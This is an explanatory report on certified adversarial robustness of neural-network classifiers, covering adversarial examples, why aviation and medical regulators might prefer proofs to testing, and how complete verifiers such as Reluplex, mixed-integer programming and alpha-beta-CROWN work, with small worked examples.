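# Certified Adversarial Robustness: Why Regulated Fields Want Complete Verification of Neural Networks, and Which Certificates They Might Accept

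## What is an adversarial input, and what does it mean to certify a network against it?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a neural network gives a wrong answer. In the best-known cases, a change to a photograph is too faint for a person to notice, but the network assigns the picture to an unrelated class. Certified robustness is the field of research that tries to rule out such failures. Its methods take a trained network, an input and a stated range of alterations, and try to prove that no alteration in that range changes the network's answer. Complete verification is the strictest of these methods because, given enough time, it always produces either the proof or an altered input that changes the answer. The subject matters most where an authority has to judge a product safe before it goes into an aircraft or a hospital.

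### Scores and margins

A classifier network turns a list of numbers into a list of scores, one per class. For an image, the input numbers are the pixels' colour values, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. They pass through a series of layers, in which each unit multiplies its inputs by weights learned in training, sums the products and adds a constant. In most of the networks relevant here, the result then goes through a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The network's answer is the class with the highest score in the last layer. The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, so a positive margin means the answer is right.

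Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, give an example small enough to do by hand, with two inputs and two classes:

- First layer: z1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), z2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- Second layer: z3 = ReLU(z1 + 3·z2), z4 = ReLU(−z1 + 2·z2)
- Scores: y1 = z3, y2 = −2·z3 − z4

For the input (1, 0), z1 and z2 are both 1, z3 is 4 and z4 is 1. The scores are 4 and −9, so the margin is 13 if class 1 is correct. Proving robustness means finding how small that margin can get when the input moves.

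### How researchers found the problem

People were fooling classifiers well before deep networks became popular. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the field to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen wording changes could get a spam e-mail past a linear filter while keeping the e-mail readable. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) used the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input changes the output fastest, to evade more complicated classifiers, including neural networks.

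The name "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. By Biggio and Roli's account, they were studying what image networks had learned, not security. They looked for the smallest change that would flip a label and expected something recognisable, such as a new background, but the changes they found were nearly invisible. For an image x, they searched for the shortest vector r such that x + r is still a valid image and the network gives it a chosen wrong label. This optimisation problem is hard to solve exactly, but an approximate method succeeded on every sample they tried. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled a set of altered photographs "ostrich". Some examples were also misclassified by networks other than the one they were made for. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, between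 2% and 87% of examples carried over in this way, depending on the pair of networks.

A comparison in that paper shows that the damage comes far more from the direction of a change than from its size. Adversarial changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy on the digits to 0%. Random noise of size 1, about sixteen times larger, made the digits hardly readable to a person, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

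Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that needs only the weighted sum. If each of n inputs changes by ε (epsilon) in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum increases by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. An image from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 colour values. With ε at 0.031, the sum can change by about 96 average weights, although no single value changes by more than about 3% of its range. Random changes mostly cancel out, so noise is much less effective.

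The same reasoning gives an attack that takes little computation. The attacker computes the gradient of the network's error with respect to every pixel, then moves each pixel by ε in the direction that increases the error. On MNIST, at an ε of 0.25, this single step made one network misclassify 89.4% of the test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Training on such examples cut the error rate to 17.9%. That is a large improvement but far from a guarantee, and it was measured against only this attack.

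### Local robustness

The property that researchers try to prove is *local robustness*. Take an input x whose correct class is y, and state a perturbation set, the collection of altered inputs that the guarantee is to cover. Usually it contains every input within distance ε of x. The network is locally robust at x if the correct class keeps the highest score throughout:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and every other class j: f_y(x′) > f_j(x′)

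Here f_y(x′) is the score of class y on the input x′. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, put the same condition as a minimisation. Find the point in the perturbation set where the margin is smallest, and check that it is still positive:

min over x′ of [ f_y(x′) − max over j ≠ y of f_j(x′) ] > 0

To certify the two-input network around (1, 0), let each input move by up to 0.5, so that x1 lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and x2 between −0.5 and 0.5. Neither x1 + x2 nor x1 − x2 can be negative in that square, so the first layer's ReLUs change nothing and the margin simplifies to 12·x1 − 6·x2 + ReLU(x1 − 3·x2). Its lowest value is 3, at the corner (0.5, 0.5). Because this is positive, the classification stays the same for all of the infinitely many inputs in the square. If ε grows to 1, the square reaches (0, 0), where both scores are zero and the classes tie, so the property fails.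 Kwiatkowska and Zhang call the distance at which this first happens, 1 in this case, the maximal safe radius.

What a proof covers also depends on how "distance" is defined. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single number in the input. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A common limit for images is an L-infinity distance of 8/255, which the University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 8* (2024) illustrates with a photograph of a car. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so each value may independently move up or down by at most 8 steps. On a 0-to-1 scale, a value of 0.60 may end up anywhere between roughly 0.57 and 0.63.

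If every value in a CIFAR-10 picture moves by the full 8 steps, the L2 distance is about 1.74. An L2 limit of 1.74 would allow that picture, but it would also allow one in which only a single pixel has changed, from black to white, which the L-infinity limit forbids. Neither measure has much to do with what people find similar. Goodfellow and colleagues justified very small values of ε on the grounds that an 8-bit image discards any detail below 1/255, so a classifier should not react to finer differences. 8/255 is well above that threshold and is best read as a benchmark convention.

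A specification is a precise statement of what is to be proved, and local robustness is only one kind. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) gives the general form: whenever the input lies in a set X, the output lies in a set Y. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) describes a much-used example, a network that gives steering advice to an unmanned aircraft to help it avoid another aircraft. The network's ten properties cover ranges of positions and speeds, rather than inputs close to a particular photograph.

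### Attack, proof and estimate

A perturbation set is too large to check one image at a time, so evidence that a network is robust across the whole set has to come from another method. If each colour value can change by up to 8 steps in either direction, it can take up to 17 values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the set around it contains up to 17^3072 images, a number with about 3,780 digits.

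Evidence about a network's robustness most often comes from an attack, a program that searches the set of allowed inputs for a counterexample. If the search succeeds, the network is not robust on that set. If it fails, we know only that this program found no counterexample in the computing time it had. Li and colleagues note that attackers have broken many defences by adapting to them. A proof of robustness covers every attack on the stated set, including those nobody has invented yet.

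Attacks and proofs put upper and lower limits on a network's true robustness across a test set. The upper limit is the share of images that survive attack. The lower limit is certified accuracy, the share that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier also proves locally robust. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10 for certified robustness. At 8/255, it classified 53.69% of unaltered images correctly, 36.69% survived AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, and 35.84% were certified, which left less than one percentage point undecided. The best certified accuracy they list at this setting is 40.39%, for a network with a special design.

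They had trained that network partly to imitate a second one, which was hardened against attacks but not designed to be verified. The second network scores higher on both measures that don't require a verifier, with 73.55% accuracy on unaltered images and 41.99% under attack. It may well be the more robust of the two, but the verifier could not prove it robust on any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds.

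An estimate of how often a network fails is a different kind of evidence from a worst-case result, and the two can differ widely for the same network. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network that scored 94.85% on unaltered images and 0% under AutoAttack. When they applied random perturbations of up to 0.03, close to 8/255, to the images it had classified correctly, its answers stayed correct 97.64% of the time. Adversarial training raised the score under AutoAttack from 0% to 46.34%, but raised the random-perturbation score only to 99.63%. Because the random-perturbation score changed so little, it is a poor guide to what an attacker can do.

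Webb and colleagues defend estimates by arguing that most applications tolerate some risk, so it is enough to show that the probability of a violation is below a threshold. That argument is reasonable for sensor noise if the random perturbations resemble the real ones, but it is weak when an attacker chooses the perturbation. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability pockets that random sampling around an image seldom hits, and an attacker will search for those pockets.

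### What a verifier's answer is worth

A verifier, the program that attempts the proof, can return three answers.

| Answer | What it means | What it is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | No input in the perturbation set violates the specification | A guarantee, if the verifier is sound |
| Counterexample | This particular input violates it | Conclusive; anyone can run the network on the input and check |
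| Unknown | The verifier reached neither result | Nothing either way about the network |

A verifier is *sound* if it never returns "proved" for a property that is false. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always returns a proof or a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound, but it is hard to build a sound verifier that also decides most cases.

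The two-input network shows how a sound method can fail to reach an answer. If the method bounds each unit separately over the same square, with ε at 0.5, it finds that z1 and z2 can each drop to 0. It then has to allow for z3 and z4 being 0 as well, so it can only prove that the margin is at least 0. It returns "unknown", although the true minimum is 3. The bound is loose because the method treats z1 and z2 as if they could both be 0 at the same point, which never happens inside the square. A complete method would go on to consider the cases separately. That can take a very long time because the problem is NP-complete (no known algorithm solves every instance quickly), so in practice even a complete verifier returns "unknown" when it runs out of time.

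Papers differ in how they use "sound" and "complete". *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) calls an algorithm complete if it recognises every true property as true. In *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024), soundness also requires that every counterexample be genuine. Under the definitions of Liu and colleagues, a sound but incomplete solver may return "violated" for a property that holds. The safeguard is to require the input that violates the property. The field's annual competition does this when tools disagree, requiring the tool that reports a violation to produce a valid counterexample (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). A correct result earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150.

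### Two meanings of "certification"

Kwiatkowska and Zhang use "certification" to mean provable guarantees on a network's individual decisions. An aviation engineer would use it in the official sense, which Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) quote in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* as a third party's "written assurance that a product, process, or service conforms to specified requirements". The requirements come from standards such as DO-178C for airborne software and ISO 26262 for road vehicles. Tambon and colleagues concluded that, as of 2021, no method existed for certifying machine-learning software in this sense, although the research literature already described many networks as "certified".

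In this report, a *certificate* is mathematical or statistical evidence that a network has a stated property, while an *approval* is a decision by a regulator or assessment body that a product may be used or sold. A certificate can support an approval, but it addresses only part of what the regulator or assessment body has to consider. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), by a working group at the French technology institute IRT Saint Exupéry, lists seven main challenges, including robustness and verifiability. The other five are probabilistic assessment, resilience, explainability, the quality and representativeness of the data, and "specifiability", or whether anyone can write down what the system is supposed to do.

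## Why do safety-critical fields ask for proof rather than more testing?

Engineers check most products by testing them, and an authority that doubts a neural network could ask its maker for more tests. People who want a proof instead make three claims: attackers find failures that tests miss, some failure rates are too low for any test to confirm, and an authority needs a result it can act on. Each claim has weaknesses, and critics object that adversarial examples have caused little harm outside the laboratory.

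### Attackers look for the worst case

A test set samples the inputs a network will usually receive, but an attacker searches for one that makes it fail. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) note in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack is enough to defeat a defence, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

Jung and Szyller (2026) point out in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* that a robust accuracy of 90% gives no information about the images that are easiest to attack. They deliberately mislabelled 1% of a network's training images, choosing ones that a reference network placed close to the border between two classes. After adversarial training, a standard attack with a limit of 8/255 succeeded on 36.82% of the ordinary images that the network had classified correctly. For the mislabelled images whose wrong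 label the network had learned, changes within the same limit brought back the original label 91.10% of the time. The 91% figure is not an estimate for ordinary images, because they chose and mislabelled these images deliberately, but it shows how much worse than average the worst cases can be.

The history of published defences is the main evidence that attack results are unreliable. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were said to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that the gradient most attacks follow was missing, random or too extreme to use. The attacks therefore failed even though adversarial examples still existed. Athalye and colleagues substituted usable approximations of the gradient and broke six of these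 defences completely and the seventh partly. The other two used adversarial training, and the better one kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ε of 0.031.

In 2018, careless testing could plausibly explain why defences kept failing. Only about a third of new defences were tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. By 2020 nearly all of them were, so Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, could check whether better testing had solved the problem. They selected thirteen defences from three leading conferences and got past every one using only well-known techniques. Most added no robustness. Almost all the original papers had tried adaptive attacks, but often ones borrowed from earlier work on a different defence.

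Defences that score well in testing still turn out to be weaker than reported. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines a defence that adds a decoy class for each real class and treats an answer in the decoy as an answer in the real one. AutoAttack pushed altered images into the decoys, where they still counted as correct, and gave the defence a score of 58.61% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. An evaluation that accounted for the decoys lowered the score to 29.52%. *DiffBreak*, a 2025 re-evaluation of defences that first clean the input with an image-generating model, found that their robustness collapses under proper testing.

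Breaking defences has also become partly automatic, although Tramèr and colleagues had said that adaptive attacks could not be automated. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that a group of AI agents broke 37% of defences as published and 87% of versions simplified for teaching. Some of the published defences may not have been running at their best settings, so a successful attack in this benchmark does not prove that a particular defence is ineffective. On the other hand, much stronger models have come out since. Carlini and colleagues count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis has shown to be ineffective.

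This record is evidence only against trusting a robustness score. Adversarial training has held up for years, although *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that it scales poorly to large models, reduces accuracy and does not carry over to other kinds of attack. The same paper notes that the guarantees of certified defences based on randomized smoothing typically do not cover every change a person would fail to notice. The comparison by Melis and colleagues also showed that certified networks do not necessarily resist attack better.

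Unlike a test score, a correct proof stays valid over time, though it covers only the family of attacks in its specification. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe ordinary defences as responses to particular attacks, whereas a certificate rules out a whole family of them. An approval may have to stand for years, and in that time a test score can fall from 58.61% to 29.52% without any change to the product.

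### The failure rates are too low to test

Civil aviation would have a problem with testing even if nobody attacked an aircraft. Its usual target for a failure that could destroy the aircraft is at most one per billion flight hours, or 10^-9 per hour. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, this number comes from an overall objective of less than one accident caused by the aircraft's systems in 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each one is allowed only a hundredth of that rate.

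A short calculation gives the amount of testing needed to confirm such a rate. Suppose that a system fails with probability δ on each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − δ)^n. To be 99% confident that the true rate is below δ, we need enough trials to make that chance at most α = 0.01:

(1 − δ)^n ≤ α, which for small δ gives n ≈ ln(1/α) / δ

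With δ at 10^-9, n is about 4.6 billion. If each trial is one flight hour, that is around 525,000 years of flying without a failure, and a single failure raises the requirement to about 6.6 billion hours. Benchmarks are far smaller. If a network made no mistakes on 10,000 test images, we could conclude, at the same confidence, only that it fails on fewer than about 1 in 2,200.

Butler and Finelli examined and rejected the ways around this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They used a slightly stricter target, a failure probability of 10^-9 over a ten-hour flight, or one failure in about 10 billion hours. At that rate, one test unit would take about 1.14 million years on average to fail once. Testing 10,000 units at once would still take 114 years, and a single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate.

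One way to try to shorten testing is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure rate per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to under 0.0008 after the sixth. A flight system that reads ten inputs a second needs a rate of about 3 × 10^-15. On the fitted trend, the program would reach that rate after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would take some 340,000 years. The problem is arguably worse for neural networks. Retraining can change every weight, so trials of the old version don't count as trials of the new one.

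The case for using redundant systems depends on their failing independently. If they do, two systems that each fail once in 32,000 hours will both fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment could establish independence at such low rates. For neural networks there is direct evidence against independence, at least under attack, since Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples made for one network can also fool another.

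Other specialists agreed. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that requirements below 10^-9 prompted their own 1990 submission on the problem. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest level, but also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

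Butler and Finelli do allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and that engineers can test quickly. If a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time to the first failure depends heavily on how often the system has to act:

| Inputs in real use | Expected test time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
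| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

They considered the exception irrelevant to flight control, which needs ten or more inputs a second, but it matters more for some uses of neural networks. A network that reads medical scans may see only a few an hour, and a computer can run it far faster than that. At 10,000 images a second, 4.6 billion runs would take a little over five days. However, nobody has 4.6 billion independent scans with known correct answers. Randomly altering a single scan avoids the need for new labels, since the correct answer stays the same, but the result then applies only to random alterations of that scan.

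Testing cannot confirm the failure rates that aviation requires, but proofs may not be able to either. A proof of local robustness around each of 10,000 images doesn't show how the network handles an image unlike any of them, and it gives no failure rate per hour. The argument for proof is strongest where the specification covers the system's whole operating range, as with the aircraft positions and speeds in the collision-avoidance example. A proof then makes it unnecessary to count failures of the specified property. Johnson and Butler concluded in *Design for Validation* that life-critical computing demands formal mathematical methods, but that these are feasible only if engineers design the system with them in mind.

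### An authority needs a yes or a no

Attack scores have no natural passing threshold for an authority to adopt. As Jung and Szyller observe, one adversarial example cannot refute a claim of, say, 60% robust accuracy, because the claim already allows for failures. But a single counterexample does disprove a claim that a network is robust throughout a stated set. If the authority fixes the specification in advance, a complete verifier can determine whether the network meets it.

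An incomplete verifier may return "unknown", which gives an authority little basis for a decision. That result would not support an approval, and a manufacturer could fairly complain about a refusal based on it. More computing time will not help if the method is too coarse, as it was for the two-input network described earlier.

When a verifier finds a counterexample, the manufacturer, the authority or a court's expert can see the wrong answer for themselves, without trusting the verifier or knowing how it works. A result of "proved" is harder for outsiders to check, because they have to trust the tool or examine its proof. Grese and Pasareanu add in *Verification of the learned model* that developers can use counterexamples to retrain the network. Their guidance also describes a more selective kind of specification. For a network that classes a driver's reactions as slow, medium or fast,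 a verifier can check that no small change to the input turns "fast" into "slow", while allowing less serious mistakes. This suits an authority concerned with particular dangerous errors.

A complete verifier gives a definite yes or no only if it finishes. When it runs out of time, it may have proved the property for part of the perturbation set, but a counterexample could lie anywhere in the rest. A timeout isn't even weak evidence that the network is fragile, since the hardened network that Melis and colleagues could not verify did well under attack. Exact methods that count failures can also take too long. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports that one such method took hours on aircraft networks with 300 neurons and more than 24 hours on slightly larger problems.

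A regulator would therefore have to decide in advance how to treat a timeout. Certified accuracy counts it as a failure, which is cautious but rejects networks that may be robust. It also favours developers who train networks to be easy to verify over those who train them to resist attack.

Under that rule, an incomplete verifier would also give a pass or a fail, so a decision does not require completeness. Completeness is useful after a refusal. If a complete verifier timed out, the maker can run it for longer and may get an answer, whereas an incomplete method may never give one. If the verifier found a counterexample, the maker can dispute only whether the specification was reasonable. A pass-or-fail test does not have to involve proof, either. Levy and Perl propose a statistical test in which an authority sets the acceptable failure probability.

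### How much harm do small, deliberate changes cause?

Verifying networks against adversarial attacks may address only a minor danger. An attacker who can alter the pixels that reach an aircraft's computer could probably do something simpler and more harmful. Levy and Perl note that aviation's methods treat failures as natural, random events and don't account for malice. The statistical tools they recommend don't either.

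Researchers have shown that attacks are possible outside a purely digital setting. Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and made a classifier mistake it for a different sign (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, 2018). Finlayson and colleagues warned that altered medical images could be used for insurance fraud (*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, 2019). Neither example is an actual incident. Even Cullen and colleagues, who call adversarial examples "a clear and present danger", write of their "potential" to affect the security of real systems. This is weak evidence for making resistance to attack a central condition of approval in aviation or medicine.

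The usual certificates also don't cover the sticker attack, because stickers change a few areas of the picture a great deal. A proof that allows each pixel to change by at most 8 steps out of 255, for example, would not have applied. The most convincing physical demonstration is therefore a stronger reason to worry about attacks in general than to want these particular proofs.

Supporters of proof can reply that a worst-case guarantee applies whether or not the disturbance is deliberate. If no input within the limit changes the answer, then no sensor noise within the limit changes it either. Random noise does cause errors, even in the adversarially trained network that Zhang and colleagues tested, which failed under 0.37% of random perturbations. That rate is small for a photo application but far above a target of one in a billion, even allowing for the difference between a rate per image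 and a rate per hour.

The strength of this reply depends on how strong the noise is. Suppose each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image receives independent noise drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 step. The chance that any value moves by more than 8 steps is then about 4 in a trillion, so a proof at 8/255 covers practically every noisy version of the image, with a level of confidence that sampling could never reach. But if the standard deviation is 2 steps, about 18% of noisy images contain at least one value that has moved more than 8 steps, and the proof does not apply to them.

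Even the favourable case assumes that real noise follows the bell curve out to eight standard deviations, and that assumption is as hard to test as the failure rate itself. Many camera problems also aren't independent noise. Glare, a dirty lens or a slight tilt can change large parts of the picture by far more than 8 steps without any attacker, and the proof doesn't cover changes that large.

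## How does complete verification settle whether a network is robust?

Complete verification works because a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Each ReLU is either active and passes its input through, or inactive and outputs zero. Once we fix the state of every ReLU, the margin is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Finding its lowest value is then a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

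A network with n ReLUs has at most 2^n combinations of ReLU states, so solving one linear program for each combination would always give the right answer. But for 300 ReLUs, that could mean solving about 2 × 10^90 linear programs. The three main families of complete methods differ mostly in how they avoid solving that many.

### An example with two ReLUs

Take a network with a single input x, whose original value is 0 and which an attacker may move anywhere between −1 and 1:

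- h1 = ReLU(x)
- h2 = ReLU(x − 0.5)
- margin = 0.6 − h1 + 2·h2

At x = 0 the margin is 0.6, and we want to know whether it stays positive over the whole range.

If we bound each unit separately, as with the earlier two-input network, h1 lies between 0 and 1 and h2 between 0 and 0.5, so the margin is at least 0.6 − 1 + 0 = −0.4. This bound doesn't settle whether the network is robust, because no input reaches it. h1 = 1 only at x = 1, and h2 = 0 only when x is at most 0.5.

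A *triangle relaxation* keeps track of x. On a graph, h1 runs flat along zero from x = −1 to x = 0 and then climbs to 1 at x = 1. The relaxation replaces this bent line with the triangle that has the same three corner points, and allows h1 to be anywhere inside it. In general, for a ReLU whose input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the output h has to satisfy:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·(z − l) / (u − l)

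The upper side of the triangle for h1 is (x + 1)/2. The margin is lowest when h1 is as large as possible and h2 is as small as possible, so it is at least 0.6 − (x + 1)/2 + 2·max(0, x − 0.5). This expression has its minimum, −0.15, at x = 0.5. The bound is better than −0.4 but still inconclusive, because at that point the triangle allows h1 to be 0.75, while its true value is 0.5.

Now split the problem on the sign of x, which decides whether h1 is active:

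- If x ≤ 0, then h1 and h2 are both 0 and the margin is 0.6.
- If x ≥ 0, then h1 equals x exactly and only h2 needs a triangle. The margin is at least 0.6 − x + 2·max(0, x − 0.5), which is lowest at x = 0.5, where it is 0.1.

Every allowed input falls under one of the two cases, so the margin is never below 0.1 and the network is robust. One split was enough, even though h2 remained undecided in the second case.

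If we change the constant from 0.6 to 0.4, the same steps lead to a counterexample. The second case now has a lower bound of −0.1 at x = 0.5, and running the real network there gives 0.4 − 0.5 + 0 = −0.1. An attack might also have found this input, but not by following the gradient from a negative x, where the margin is flat and the gradient gives no direction to move in.

### Splitting only when necessary

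*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) builds on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex gives every variable a trial value and corrects values that lie outside their limits, until all the values are within their limits or it can show that this is impossible. Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows an output value that doesn't match the input. It corrects values outside their limits first, then mismatched ReLU pairs.

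To verify the two-ReLU example, the solver searches for a violation, meaning an x between −1 and 1 with a margin of 0 or less. It might start with x = 0, h1 = 0.6 and h2 = 0. The margin is then 0, but h1 should be 0. Raising x to 0.6 makes h1 correct, but h2 should now be 0.1. Correcting h2 raises the margin to 0.2, which is too high, so the solver keeps adjusting the values.

After repairing the same ReLU five times, a threshold that Katz and colleagues chose by experiment, the solver splits on that ReLU. If h1 is inactive, the margin is at least 0.6. If h1 is active, the conflict with h2 continues until the solver splits on h2 too, and neither of the resulting linear problems has a solution. Since no case contains a violation, the network is robust.

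Waiting before splitting saves work because many ReLUs never need a split. During the search, the solver derives tighter limits on the variables, which settle any ReLU whose input can no longer change sign. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs settled all the others. The solver also looks for the split that caused each contradiction. If it has made eight nested splits and the contradiction comes from the fifth, it can abandon the sixth, seventh and eighth together.

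*Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* compares Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries about aircraft networks, with a limit of four hours per query. Two of the solvers answered none, two answered two each, and Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, answered three in about a second each but timed out on the rest. Reluplex answered all eight, in between 2 and 93 seconds. All eight queries had solutions, so the comparison did not test how well the solvers prove that no solution exists.

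### One binary variable for each undecided ReLU

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, gave each undecided ReLU a variable a that can be only 0 or 1. With the same l, u, z and h as before, they described the ReLU exactly by:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

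When a is 1, the last condition becomes h ≤ z, which together with h ≥ z means h must equal z. When a is 0, the third condition becomes h ≤ 0, so h must be 0. A ReLU whose input cannot change sign does not need the variable a.

The two-ReLU example has two of these variables and so four combinations. One is impossible because it requires x to be both at most 0 and at least 0.5. The other three give minimum margins of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1. If we let each a take any value between 0 and 1, the conditions describe exactly the triangle, as Tjeng and colleagues point out. A solver that starts from this looser version gets −0.15 as its first bound and then has to split on the binary variables, much as we did by hand.

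The conditions include the limits l and u, so loose limits make the triangles larger and the search longer. When Katz and colleagues wrote their queries as a mixed-integer program for Gurobi, they used one very large constant in place of individual limits, and Gurobi timed out whenever it had to split. Tjeng and colleagues put much of their effort into tightening the limits. Their program first computes rough limits with interval arithmetic, then solves a linear program for tighter ones only if the rough limits leave the sign of the ReLU's input undecided. It also drops any class whose highest possible score is below another class's lowest possible score.

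One test used a robustly trained network for handwritten digits, with ε at 0.1. The full method, which computes limits only over inputs within ε of the original image, took an average of 3.52 seconds per image, nearly all of it spent computing those limits. At least half of the images needed no search. Computing the limits over all valid images instead raised the average time to 57.96 seconds and the number of subproblems examined per image from 2 to about 650.

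Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer programming verifier found the smallest change that fools a network 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex did. Gurobi's poor result in the Reluplex comparison was therefore weak evidence against mixed-integer programming in general. For one digit-recognition network at ε = 0.1, the verifier found a counterexample for 4.38% of the test images and proved the network robust on all the others, so no image was left undecided.

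### Branch and bound

Solving thousands of linear programs is slow and makes poor use of graphics processors (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. Branch and bound therefore combines splitting with bounds that are faster to compute. Bunel and colleagues introduced it as a general framework for neural networks in 2018. Kwiatkowska and Zhang explain that Reluplex fits the framework, since it splits on ReLUs and bounds each case by ignoring some of the ReLU conditions.

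Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, set out the usual procedure:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin for the whole problem. If it is positive, the property holds.
2. If it isn't, choose an undecided ReLU and create two subproblems, one with the ReLU active and one with it inactive.
3. Compute a bound for each subproblem. Discard those with a positive bound and split the others again.
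4. Stop when no subproblems remain, which proves the property, or when a subproblem with every ReLU fixed still fails, which disproves it.

The search has to end because each split fixes one more ReLU. After at most n splits along any path, the subproblem contains no undecided ReLU, and a linear program can solve it exactly.

The best-known verifier of this kind is α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition in 2025 and 2026. It computes its bounds by bound propagation. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains the method step by step. The verifier starts from the formula for the margin and works backwards through the network, replacing each undecided ReLU with a straight line that lies above or below it, until only the inputs are left. The lowest value of the resulting linear formula is easy to calculate without solving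 a linear program.

The upper line is the top side of the triangle. For the lower line, any slope α between 0 and 1 is valid, as long as the line passes through zero. Applied to h2 in the example, this gives:

margin ≥ 0.6 − (x + 1)/2 + 2α·(x − 0.5)

| Slope α | Lower bound for x between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 |
| 0.25 | −0.15 |
| 1 | −2.4 |

All three bounds are correct, but a bad slope makes the bound useless. The verifier improves its slopes by following the gradient of the bound, and in this example it would reach the triangle's bound of −0.15 at a slope of 0.25. Once h1 is known to be active, the best slope for h2 becomes 0.5. The terms in x then cancel, so the bound is a constant 0.1.

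The β in the name refers to the splits. In the example, assuming that h1 is active cuts the input range in half. In a deeper network, the inputs that make a hidden unit active can form a complicated shape, and ordinary bound propagation cannot use the assumption that the unit is active. The verifier therefore adds this condition to its formula with an adjustable weight, β, which it tunes along with the slopes.

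A subproblem covers fewer inputs than the problem it came from, so its true minimum cannot be lower, but adjustable slopes sometimes make its computed bound lower. Ren and colleagues recorded the searches of α,β-CROWN on five image networks. On four of them, more than 97% of the search paths had a bound that never got worse, compared with 72.3% on the fifth. A worse bound slows the search but doesn't make the result wrong. Because the bound mostly improved steadily, Ren and colleagues could skip some of the intermediate subproblems, which cut average verification time by 17% to 30%.

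A verifier can also split the input range instead of the ReLUs. The tutorial by Li and colleagues describes a simple rule that halves the widest input range, and another that halves the range of the input with the largest estimated effect on the bound. A GPU can process tens of thousands of the pieces at once. This works well for a network with five inputs but not for a CIFAR-10 image, where halving the range of each of the 3,072 colour values once would produce 2^3072 pieces. Splitting inputs may also never finish if the lowest margin is exactly zero, whereas splitting ReLUs always finishes.

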